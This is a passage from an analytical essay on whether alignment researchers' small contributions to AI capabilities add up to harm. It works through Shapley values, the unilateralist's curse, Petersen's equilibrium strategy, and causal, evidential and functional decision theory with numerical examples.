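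Budolfson describes a disturbing consequence of accepting the excuse. Factory farmers could deliberately produce so much surplus meat that no single purchase affected how many animals they raised. Buying their meat would then do no harm, because the farmers had behaved even worse. Similarly, an AI company could promise to develop any method that others held back. If people believed the promise, the excuse would allow everyone else to develop these methods.

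Chappell thinks a moral theory is at fault only when the people who successfully follow it cause the collective harm themselves. That does not happen when one careful researcher works among companies that would go ahead regardless. It might happen if, as Ngo believes, the people who would replace that researcher are also safety researchers.

### Dividing up the credit

Adding individual counterfactual impacts gives a total of two companies for the two founders who needed each other, and zero for two laboratories that release the same harmful method at the same time. The individual figures are correct, since each describes what would have changed if that party alone had acted differently.

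In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total among its contributors. If they join one at a time, each changes the total by some amount. A contributor's share, called the Shapley value, is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining.

When the first founder joins, there is still no company, so the second gets all the credit. Each founder comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of half the company's value. With the two laboratories, the first to join causes the harm and the second adds nothing. Each laboratory comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is half the harm.

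| | Counterfactual impact of each | Sum | Shapley value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two indispensable founders | 1 company | 2 companies | ½ company | 1 company |
| Two laboratories, either sufficient for 10 days of acceleration | 0 days | 0 days | 5 days | 10 days |

Contributors don't always get equal shares. Suppose a safety team invents a method that brings dangerous AI forward by 12 days if at least one of two companies uses it. The team and the companies can join in six possible orders. In four of them, the team joins after at least one company and causes all 12 days. Each company causes them in only one order, when the team joins first and that company joins second. Averaging over the six orders gives the team a Shapley value of 8 days and each company 2.

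These numbers also depend on whom we include. If a third company could have used the method, the team's value rises to 9 days and each company's falls to 1, even though the team has done nothing different and the acceleration is still 12 days. Before calculating Shapley values for RLHF, we would have to decide whether to include chip makers, investors, rival laboratories and the people who might have invented it later.

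Shapley values can help a group divide credit, costs or prize money, because the shares always add up to the total. They are less suitable for dividing blame. Parfit thought there was no fixed amount of blame to divide, so two people who commit a murder together do not each deserve half the blame of a lone murderer.

Using Shapley values to make decisions can lead to Parfit's first mistake. Kagan gives an example in which five people save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. Each rescuer's Shapley value is five lives. A rescuer who relied on this number would stay with the group instead of leaving to save one other person, who would then die unnecessarily.

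But counterfactual impact can mislead two groups when each treats the other's decision as fixed. Suppose two laboratories are about to publish different safety papers that reveal the same training trick. Revealing the trick does 10 units of harm, whether one paper reveals it or both do. Each paper also does 3 units of good.

| | B publishes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | −4 | −7 |
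| **A holds back** | −7 | 0 |

If A is sure that B will publish, A should publish too, because holding back would lose 3 units of good without preventing any harm. B can reason the same way, and if both publish, the total is −4, whereas it would be 0 if both held back. If both used Shapley values, each would count 5 units of harm against 3 of good and hold back. But if only A used them and B still published, the total would be −7, the worst in the table.

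Parfit discussed a case with the same structure, which he took from the philosopher Donald Regan. Parfit thought each person should predict what the other will do and choose the act with the best expected outcome. If q is the probability that B holds back, A's paper does 10 × q units of expected harm and 3 units of good, so A should hold back if q is above 30 per cent. The Shapley value of 5 units is the right estimate of the expected harm only when q is 50 per cent.

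If publishing did no good, A should hold back whenever there was any chance that B would too. Parfit made the same point about overdetermined harms, arguing that when holding back has no downside, even a slight chance that enough others will do the same is sufficient reason to hold back. In alignment research, holding back usually gives up some benefit, so a researcher has to estimate how likely the others are to hold back, and perhaps also whether their choices tend to match the researcher's own.

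## Is this a case of the unilateralist's curse?

Conjecture raised the unilateralist's curse separately from its point that small accelerations add up. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out a simple mathematical model of the curse. The model fits some of the ways safety-minded people can speed up AI, but it fits the slow accumulation of small advances badly.

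### The model

One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Although many other people could have imported rabbits and had not, their restraint did not prevent the damage once Austin acted.

In the model, N agents can each undertake the same initiative, and all of them aim to serve the common good. The initiative has a true value V*, which is negative if it does harm. The agents don't know V*, so each forms an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error independent of the other agents' errors. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

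Suppose V* is negative, so nobody should act.

1. An agent holds back if V* + d is zero or less, which means that d is no larger than −V*. The probability of this is F(−V*).
2. Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N.
3. Otherwise at least one of them goes ahead, so the probability of the harmful act is P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

If V* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is about 0.84. A single agent then wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time, but the probability that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased towards optimism.

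The agents would almost never pass up a good initiative. If V* is +1, all ten would have to misjudge it, which happens about once in 100 million times. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth. But when any member can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further above the truth as the group grows.

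The problem is milder when an initiative needs more than one supporter. With the same ten agents and V* = −1, the probability of the harmful act is 49 per cent if two agents must support it, 20 per cent if three must, and 0.2 per cent if six must. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, describes acting alone and requiring consensus as two ends of a spectrum. A small group of optimists can therefore cause much the same problem as a single one.

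### The parallel with auctions

Economists had already studied a similar problem called the winner's curse. Bidders at an auction each estimate what an item is worth, and whoever has the highest estimate usually wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, and the winner overpays. A careful bidder considers what the item would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower, and bids accordingly.

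An agent who might act alone can reason in the same way. The agent's decision matters only if nobody else would act, so the agent should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it not worth doing. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious this should make people if the values of initiatives and the errors in estimating them both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, each should require about 1.

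To see where the two-agent figure comes from, suppose one agent estimates the value at exactly 0.54. Values and errors vary equally in this example, so the best guess from that estimate alone is half of it, or 0.27. But the agent's choice matters only if the other agent's estimate is below 0.54. If it is, the expected value falls to zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer acting to holding back.

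With four agents, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the probability that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. But they then miss an initiative worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, which almost never happens with a threshold of 0. To choose the right threshold, agents have to know roughly how many others could act, which an AI researcher with an unpublished idea may find hard to estimate.

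### When everyone allows for the curse

In the LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, Sami Petersen accepted the mathematics but objected that people tend to describe the curse as affecting any well-meaning group, when the main result depends on agents who naively follow their own estimates.

He imagined n scientists who each decide whether to write a risky paper. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist gets a private signal that is right with probability p. Suppose everyone simply follows their signal. A scientist with a favourable signal makes a difference only if the other n − 1 all stay silent, and in that case all of their signals were unfavourable. The probability that the paper is good is then

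1/(1 + [p/(1 − p)]^(n − 2)).

With 15 scientists and signals that are right 75 per cent of the time, this is about one in 1.6 million, so the scientist should not write. Everyone following their own signal is therefore not an equilibrium, because a scientist could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Permanent silence isn't the answer either. If everyone always stays silent, their silence reveals nothing about their signals, and a scientist with a favourable signal should trust it and write. Petersen looked for a strategy between the two, in which scientists never write after an unfavourable signal and write with probability p_g after a favourable one. Let q be how confident a scientist has to be that the paper is good before wanting it written. The scientist is willing to randomise only when writing and staying silent look equally good, which requires

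[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − p × p_g)/(1 − (1 − p) × p_g)]^(n − 1) = q/(1 − q).

The second bracket compares how likely another scientist is to stay silent about a good paper and about a bad one. Solving for p_g gives

p_g = (x − 1)/(p(1 + x) − 1), where x = [(1 − q)p/(q(1 − p))]^(1/(n − 1)),

provided that the result is between 0 and 1. For 15 scientists, 75 per cent accuracy and a threshold of 50 per cent, x is 3^(1/14), or about 1.082. This makes p_g about 0.15, so a scientist with a favourable signal should write about 15 per cent of the time.

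The idea of randomising was not entirely new. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) described agents who see a green light that is right 75 per cent of the time, and observed that they should sometimes ignore it. Petersen calculated how often they should do so, and showed what happens as the group grows.

The scientists still make many mistakes. The table applies his assumptions to four ways of deciding.

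| How the 15 scientists decide | A bad paper appears | A good paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own signal | 98.7% | almost never |
| Each randomises as in the equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| One of them decides for everyone | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Allowing for the curse more than halves the probability of a bad paper, but even with an unlimited number of scientists, a bad paper would still appear 42 per cent of the time and a good one would fail to appear 19 per cent of the time. Fifteen careful scientists who cannot talk to each other make slightly more mistakes overall than one scientist who decides for all of them. They learn little from each other's silence, because a silent colleague may have had an unfavourable signal, or may have had a favourable one and decided at random not to publish. A vote does better because it counts all 15 signals.

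It is uncertain whether real people reason this carefully. Petersen cites an experiment in which mock jurors took into account that their votes mattered only in certain cases, and a study of American federal auctions in which firms largely avoided the winner's curse. But the essay on digital minds cites evidence that people in policy, AI research, medicine and law tend to reason in ways that lead to the unilateralist's curse. Firms that bid repeatedly for similar items find out when they have overpaid, while a researcher who publishes a capabilities insight rarely gets such clear feedback.

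### One act or many

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, once one scientist has published a secret, a second publication does no further harm. But in Conjecture's adding-up argument, each acceleration is supposed to bring dangerous AI a little closer, whatever the others have already done.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good sometimes depends only on the largest contribution or only on the smallest, rather than on the sum of all contributions. He called these the best-shot and weakest-link rules. Harms can follow the same rules. The unilateralist's curse resembles the best-shot rule, whereas the adding-up argument assumes a sum.

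Both kinds of harm can occur in the same field, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt describes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018). Each citation of dangerous information that is already public seems nearly harmless, but many citations together make the technical details easy for anyone to find. A single well-meaning scientist can also release a dangerous technique that nobody can take back.

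Neither Hirshleifer nor Esvelt applied the distinction to AI research, so the comparison below is this report's own extension of Bostrom and colleagues' model. Suppose each researcher has a different project with a true value of −1 and judges it with the same errors as before. Each goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The table compares the average harm from these projects with that from a single initiative that any of the researchers could undertake.

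| Number of agents | Average harm if one act is enough | Average harm if every act adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 16 |

With ten agents, the unilateralist's curse gives an 82 per cent chance of one harm, while the separate projects cause an average of 1.6 harms. The expected number of harms from separate projects grows in proportion to the number of agents, while under the curse it can never exceed one.

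The two calculations give similar results when the chance that anyone acts is small. *marginal risk is bs*, a post criticising AI companies that consider only the risk they add to everyone else's, describes ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, for a total of 10 per cent. If each company instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing the same disaster, the total would be 9.6 per cent. But a commenter showed that the results diverge when the risks are large. In their example, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous level of AI, and the first to reach it has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two developers produce a total risk of 86.4 per cent, and a third adds only 2.88 percentage points. The post's author agreed that the simple sum works better for small risks.

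The unilateralist's curse also creates a bias towards action that none of the individuals has, whereas adding up does not. Suppose half of all possible projects are worth +1 and half are worth −1. If any of ten researchers could undertake each project, they would carry out nearly all of the good ones and 82 per cent of the bad ones. If the researchers have separate projects, they will carry out 84 per cent of the good ones and 16 per cent of the bad ones, however many researchers there are. So if alignment researchers as a whole accelerate AI too much through many small projects, the cause must be something in their individual decisions, such as ignoring small harms or being too optimistic.

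This changes the advice for researchers. A potential unilateralist should assume that everyone else has held back, because their own choice matters only in that case. The effect of a small, separate acceleration does not depend on whether others hold back, so the researcher has no reason to assume this. In Petersen's example, a researcher with a favourable signal about such a project should still think there is a 75 per cent chance that it is good.

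Actually seeing other people hold back, however, can be strong evidence against going ahead. Suppose ten researchers have similar projects, which are either all good or all bad depending on whether faster AI progress is harmful at present. One researcher has a favourable signal, which on its own puts the chance that the projects are good at 75 per cent. She then sees that six of the others have declined to go ahead and three have gone ahead. If everyone followed their own signal, that chance falls to 10 per cent. If all nine had declined, it would fall to about 0.015 per cent.

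Restraint is evidence only if people considered a project and decided against it because of its effects. They may instead never have thought of it, or lacked the computing power. The essay on digital minds advises anyone with a new idea to ask whether others have had it and, if so, why they did not act. In AI research, one of these other explanations will often be plausible, since Conjecture itself argued that an idea obvious to one researcher can go unused for years.

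### Which kinds of acceleration fit

Publishing a secret fits the model well. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism until the late 1970s. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it, because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy out of the public's hands. If ten AI groups know an unpublished training method, the group most optimistic about publishing it can likewise decide for all ten.

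The secret may already seem obvious to some people in a field. When a team assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA, experts in synthetic biology already knew this was possible. Esvelt argued that the published methods and the news coverage still informed many people who would not have worked it out. Chain-of-thought prompting would be a similar case if Conjecture's account of its history is right. But if the laboratories had often discussed the technique, as Christiano claims, any publication would have revealed little.

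The curse can also affect when people publish. Suppose ten groups know a method, and each estimates the date from which publishing it will do more good than harm. If their estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one year, and each group publishes on the date it estimates, the first will on average publish about a year and a half too soon. With two groups, the first will publish about seven months too soon. This makes the method available substantially earlier, though the arrival of dangerous AI would normally move by less.

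If ten agents can each undertake a harmful initiative worth −1 and all follow their own estimates, each faces a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will act. An agent who appeals to replaceability, saying "someone else would have done it", is therefore usually right. But the agent's choice makes a difference only in the remaining 21 per cent of cases, when all nine others have judged the initiative harmful.

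One party can also start a race that affects everyone. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody, and other physicists who had noticed the same thing may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

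OpenAI's release of ChatGPT resembles the unilateralist's curse more than the research on RLHF does. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, but that made little difference once OpenAI released ChatGPT. The resemblance is incomplete because the two companies were also commercial rivals and OpenAI did not expect a boom.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to the race for AGI. In its account, each developer believes its rivals are less careful, rushes to build AGI first, and so makes catastrophe more likely for everyone. This is a real danger, but it doesn't fit the original model, which assumes an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. Developers who each trust only themselves disagree about who should build AGI, and they could all keep racing even if they agreed about how dangerous it was.

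A joint pause raises the same problem in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues note that their model also covers cases where any one agent can spoil an initiative, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Suppose ten companies agree to stop training larger models, and the pause has a true value of +1. If each company uses its own estimate to decide whether to stay in the pause, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will mistakenly leave. The whole pause fails only if the others then resume training, which is likely if they fear falling behind.

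A researcher who incidentally accelerates AI, for example by making models slightly better at following instructions, usually doesn't reveal a secret, start a race or break an agreement. Several teams made RLHF useful through a series of such steps over several years, and no single step decided the outcome for everyone.

### Shared errors and private incentives

The model assumes that people make independent mistakes. Alignment researchers read much of the same work and often rely on the same forecasts, so they will tend to be wrong together, which weakens the curse. If half the variance in the ten agents' errors is shared, the probability that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls from 82 to about 54 per cent. If they all make exactly the same error, it falls to 16 per cent, the same as for a single agent.

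Shared errors leave the average harm from separate projects at 1.6 but make the result more extreme. If the ten researchers always err together, there is an 84 per cent chance that none of them does harm and a 16 per cent chance that all ten do. A vote would not help in that case, because everyone would vote the same way.

A bias towards optimism makes both problems worse. If every agent overestimates the value by 1 on average, each has a 50 per cent chance of undertaking an initiative worth −1. With ten agents, the chance that at least one does so is 99.9 per cent, and if their projects are separate, an average of five harms would result. Bostrom and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that such a bias is unrelated to the curse, since it could also mislead the only person able to act. A general bias towards pessimism could offset the curse, though they thought this might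 be rare.

People have reasons to overrate their own projects. The essay on digital minds mentions that people tend to favour their own ideas. It also points out that those who are worse at judging projects will more often act alone when they shouldn't, and are likely to carry the projects out worse. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the career incentives in biology, where universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers decided not to publish, and funders increasingly require researchers to share their data.

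Conjecture thought that money and prestige had a similar effect in AI. Rohin Shah replied that this did not match his experience at DeepMind or at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. He suggested that many alignment researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and that their peers respect them more for working on safety. Conjecture answered that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too, and that many of them work at companies that build advanced AI. Shah and Conjecture could both be right about different people. Researchers at those companies are more exposed to commercial incentives and better placed to cause a large acceleration.

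Career incentives matter more for the adding-up argument than for the curse. The curse can occur with only one optimist, and a large enough group will contain one even if nobody has anything to gain. Many small accelerations add up to more than unbiased researchers would choose only if something pushes many researchers' decisions in the same direction, and career incentives could do that.

### Has acting alone usually been good?

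Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. They discussed several ways to follow it, including deliberation and deferring to a vote. They also admitted it was not at all clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed the principle, since much of what people now consider progress came from dissidents.

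*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, builds on this admission. Its examples of people who did good by defying those around them include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to persuade doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that people already face many pressures to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of punishment, and that a general principle of conformity would only add to them. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, it says people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should explain what harm it would do.

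Several of these examples do not fit the model. As a commenter pointed out, the curse arises among people with a common goal, and many famous dissidents opposed people who wanted something else. Slaveholders, for example, did not share Tubman's goal. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, is a harder case. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that he might still have been justified if one also counted the views of outsiders, such as the American public.

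They gave three further replies across their two versions. First, people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the failures. Second, the curse may have done good in the past by counteracting too much deference to authority. If so, removing it would help only where that deference has since weakened, and they thought this might have happened in science, which now rewards originality. Third, centuries of defiant research may amount to one large bet on science that succeeded by luck, so the number of successes is weaker evidence than it seems.

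Excessive caution also does harm in the present. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Other laboratories later obtained the strain and found that an existing antitoxin did work. Keeping the sequence secret had limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment.

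The LessWrong post is right that the curse alone cannot show that a project is harmful, and a researcher should not abandon good work just because it is unpopular. The post's claim about dangerous technologies applies less well to AI. Even people who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether a particular advance makes that more or less likely, and the curse is strongest when a harmful act looks nearly worthwhile. And if the safety motives that Amodei and his colleagues professed were sincere, altruists were more than a minor factor in the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

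Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, accepted the model in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), but argued that in practice institutions often keep the curse under control, even when the individuals within them reason badly. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later tests exist to detect the dangers. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are too optimistic about their own companies, but society benefits from letting them try.

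Armstrong thought the curse deserved more attention where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, where regulation is weak, or where a technology is new. He named future AI as an example of all three, but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016. His drug example suggests that a safety researcher could ask whether anyone will check for harm between publication and use. A company that reads about a better training method can try it in its next model and has little reason to ask whether the method should have stayed secret.

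## Should each researcher choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons alike?

Conjecture objected that Christiano's reasoning would do great harm if every alignment researcher shared it. This is a separate objection only if the reasoning can be right for each researcher but wrong for all of them together, which is often impossible.

Suppose that researchers all want the same thing, that the effects of their projects simply add up, and that each researcher correctly counts all the good (b) and all the harm (h) their own project does. The total effect of n projects is then

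(b₁ − h₁) + (b₂ − h₂) + … + (bₙ − hₙ).

If every project does more good than harm, the total good exceeds the total harm. For example, if 300 projects each do 3 units of good and 1 unit of harm, together they do 900 units of good and 300 units of harm. Asking "what if everyone did that?" multiplies both by 300, so the good still outweighs the harm. If all the researchers held back, they would prevent the 300 units of harm but lose the 900 units of safety benefit.

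The verdict can change if people round small harms down to zero. But a project is harmful by itself if its neglected harm outweighs its good, so researchers can avoid this mistake without considering what anyone else does, as Parfit came to think.

When effects do not simply add up, counting properly is harder, because the effect of one project depends on how many others go ahead.

### A hundred projects

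Suppose 100 researchers can each run one project. Each project brings 1 unit of benefit, and k projects together do 0.01k² units of harm. Harm might grow like this if AI developers can do little with a few published ideas but can combine the ideas in a large collection in many ways.

A researcher who judges a project as if it were the only one sees 1 unit of benefit and 0.01 units of harm, so the project looks excellent. But if all 100 researchers go ahead, together they produce 100 units of benefit and 100 units of harm, for a net benefit of zero.

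The harm that the kth project adds is

0.01k² − 0.01(k − 1)² = 0.01(2k − 1).

| Projects | Total benefit | Total harm | Net gain | Harm added by the last project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.99 |
| 51 | 51 | 26.01 | 24.99 | 1.01 |
| 75 | 75 | 56.25 | 18.75 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.99 |

Researchers who compare a project's benefit with the harm it adds will stop at 50 projects, for a net gain of 25 units. Those who make Parfit's first mistake, and instead assign each project an equal share of the total harm, will count only 0.5 units of harm per project at that point and continue. That average doesn't reach 1 unit, the benefit of each project, until all 100 projects are under way, when the net gain has fallen to zero.

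"What if everyone did that?" is a poor guide here. The net gain is zero whether everyone goes ahead or nobody does. The best policy is for half of the researchers to go ahead. If they cannot agree on which half, each could toss a coin, which gives an average net gain of 24.75.

Causal decision theory supports the coin toss too. If the other 99 researchers toss coins, on average 49.5 of them go ahead, and one more project adds exactly 1 unit of expected harm. No researcher can improve the expected result by doing something else. A causal decision theorist therefore needs a good estimate of how many others will go ahead, but doesn't have to imagine choosing for everyone.

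### Ten groups

Overdetermination is a harder problem. Suppose ten groups can each gain 1 unit for safety by proceeding with a project, but if two or more proceed, they cause a single loss of 100, perhaps because two competitors are enough to start a race. All ten groups care only about the total.

| Groups that proceed | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 |
| 2 | −98 |
| 9 | −91 |
| 10 | −90 |

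If all ten groups proceed, the total is −90. A group that stopped alone would lower it to −91, because it would give up its own benefit without preventing the loss. Each group is therefore right that stopping alone would make things worse.

Causal decision theory doesn't always lead to this result. Joining in does harm only if exactly one other group proceeds, when it turns a total of +1 into −98. Otherwise it adds 1 unit. If p₁ is the probability that exactly one other group proceeds, the expected effect of joining in is

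(1 − p₁) × 1 − p₁ × 99 = 1 − 100p₁.

A group should therefore hold back if p₁ is above 1 per cent. If each of the other nine has an independent 50 per cent chance of proceeding, p₁ is 9/512, or about 1.8 per cent, so holding back is better. The same is true whenever each group's chance of proceeding is between about 0.1 and 54 per cent. Above that range, at least two others are very likely to proceed, so holding back is unlikely to prevent the loss. If all ten groups are confident that the others will proceed, they will all proceed, making their forecasts correct.

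### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Some philosophers think the ten groups should not treat each other's choices as fixed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) discusses a simpler case, in which two psychological twins, who reason alike, sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that twin gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

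A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does. The other twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act they would be most glad to learn they had chosen. In this case that act is cooperating, because if one twin cooperates, the other almost certainly does too. Each twin should also cooperate under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. On this theory, both twins are carrying out the same reasoning, so each should reach whichever conclusion would have the best results if both reached it.

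If the ten groups reason exactly alike, both theories recommend holding back, because the realistic totals are 0 if all hold back and −90 if all proceed. A causal decision theorist who expects the other nine to proceed will proceed.

Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree when a choice and an outcome share a cause. Suppose investment booms lead researchers to publish more and also speed up AI. Publishing is then a sign of faster progress, but withholding a paper would not end the boom. This correlation is a reason not to publish under a simple version of evidential decision theory, but not under functional decision theory, because the boom doesn't depend on the researcher's reasoning. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that evidential decision theory can often avoid this mistake too. A researcher who already knows about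 the boom learns nothing more about it from their own decision to publish.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reached a similar conclusion about cooperation in 1983. He argued that ideal reasoners who face the same situation and rely only on reasoning must all arrive at the same answer. He compared them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. Each reasoner should therefore give the answer that would be best if everyone gave it, an idea he called superrationality. For the ten groups, the superrational answer is also to hold back.

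This gives a total of 0, although +1 is possible if one group proceeds and nine hold back. Groups that reason identically have no way to choose which one proceeds. Letting each group decide at random hardly helps, because even the best probability of proceeding, about 0.1 per cent, gives an average gain of less than 0.01. If the groups differ, they may also disagree about whose project should go ahead. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011, unrelated to the company) warns that superrationality breaks down when agents are not identical or do not know that they are. Such agents then have to negotiate over who gets most of the gains.

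The case for holding back also depends on how the groups' choices match. Suppose the other nine groups will all proceed if this one does. If it holds back, there is a chance r that all nine hold back too, and otherwise all nine proceed. The expected total from holding back is then −91 × (1 − r), which is better than the −90 from proceeding if r is above about 1.1 per cent. Evidential decision theory would therefore favour holding back even if the groups' choices were only this weakly linked.

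Suppose instead that each of the nine decides separately whether to follow. At least eight must hold back to prevent the loss, so restraint is worthwhile only if each is at least about 59 per cent likely to follow. At 50 per cent, the expected total is −93.5, which is worse than if everyone had proceeded. A researcher who moderately resembles each of the others can therefore have less reason to hold back than one who has a small chance of reasoning exactly as they all do.

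### Parfit, Regan and Roemer

People can see that the result would be bad if they all acted on their reasons, without believing that their own choices are evidence of what others will choose. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they are certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had.

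Parfit thought that people who each pursue their own interests could all end up worse off. Suppose that each of the 100 researchers keeps the whole unit of benefit from their project, perhaps as a better career, but suffers only a hundredth of the total harm. Even the hundredth project harms the researcher who does it by only 0.02 units, so everyone goes ahead and ends up with no net gain. If each had done half a project, each would have gained 0.25 units. Parfit thought much of ordinary morality could fail in the same way, because it tells people to give priority to their own children, pupils or patients. Heads of AI companies who each give priority to their own company's success can end up in the same position.

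Parfit argued that consequentialism could not be self-defeating in this sense because it gives everyone the same aim. The case of the ten groups is consistent with his argument. Each group would be doing what was best in its circumstances whether all ten proceeded or exactly one did, so failure is possible but not certain.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button. The result is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best thing possible given what the other did, yet they have missed the best result. Regan proved that people must each do what is individually best to reach the best joint result, but that doing so does not guarantee it.

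Choosing as if for both of them would solve this case, since each would push. But Regan gave another case in which both pushing is worth 3 units, one pushing is worth 4, and neither pushing is worth 0. If each chooses the act that would be best for both to do, they both push and get 3, though they could have had 4 if only one had pushed. Acting as if everyone will follow the same rule is also risky when others won't. If Poof doesn't push in the first case, Whiff reduces the total from 6 units to 0 by pushing. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, says that theories of this kind fail when only one person satisfies them.

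Regan's solution is that each person should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it is going to do. The table applies this to the ten groups.

| Groups that will proceed regardless | Total if all the rest hold back | Total if all the rest proceed | Best plan for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −90 | One proceeds, for a total of +1 |
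| 1 | +1 | −90 | All nine hold back |
| 2 | −98 | −90 | All eight proceed |

The philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed an earlier version of this idea as either circular or self-contradictory. The worry is that whether one person counts as a cooperator may depend on whether the others do, and vice versa. Regan argued that this circle was harmless. He also proved that no theory that only tells people which act to choose can guarantee that its followers, however few or many, always do the best they can as a group. They also need a procedure for finding each other. For alignment researchers, this will usually mean talking to each other, and causal decision theory already counts the effects of conversations on people's choices.

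In *Kantian optimization*, the economist John Roemer (2015) describes cooperators who choose by asking what would happen if everyone scaled their actions up or down by the same factor. Economists usually assume instead that each person asks what would happen if they alone acted differently. Roemer's idea echoes Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow.

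In the version with self-interested researchers, suppose each can do any fraction x of a project. If they all do x, each gets x − x², which is highest when x is one half. Each then gains 0.25 units, for a total of 25, which is as much as researchers with a shared goal can achieve. Roemer (2018) states a more general theorem for games in which more activity by one person always helps the others, or always harms them. Under this theorem, if no player would want to rescale everyone's actions, nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off.

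This depends on everyone asking Roemer's question. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, studied what happens when a Kantian meets a selfish player, who asks only what is best for themselves. To illustrate their result, suppose that each unit a player contributes gives each player a benefit of 1, and that contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. Two selfish players contribute 1 unit each and get 1.5 each. Two Kantians contribute 2 units each and get 2 each. But a Kantian paired with a selfish player contributes about 1.62 units and gets about 1.31, while the selfish player gets about 2.12.

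Sloev and Lianos found that the selfish player loses this advantage if Kantians scale only the part of a contribution that exceeds what a selfish player would make. A selfish player's extra contribution is zero and stays zero when scaled, so the Kantian has no reason to contribute extra either. Both then get 1.5, while two Kantians still get 2. An alignment team could similarly count only restraint beyond what a purely commercial rival would show. It would then hold back alongside others who did the same, but not alongside a rival that showed no such restraint.

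Economists and philosophers disagree about whether Kantian optimisation is rational for self-interested people or depends on other motives. Researchers who share a goal have less need for it, because the hundred projects produce almost the same net gain without it if each researcher counts the harm their own project adds.

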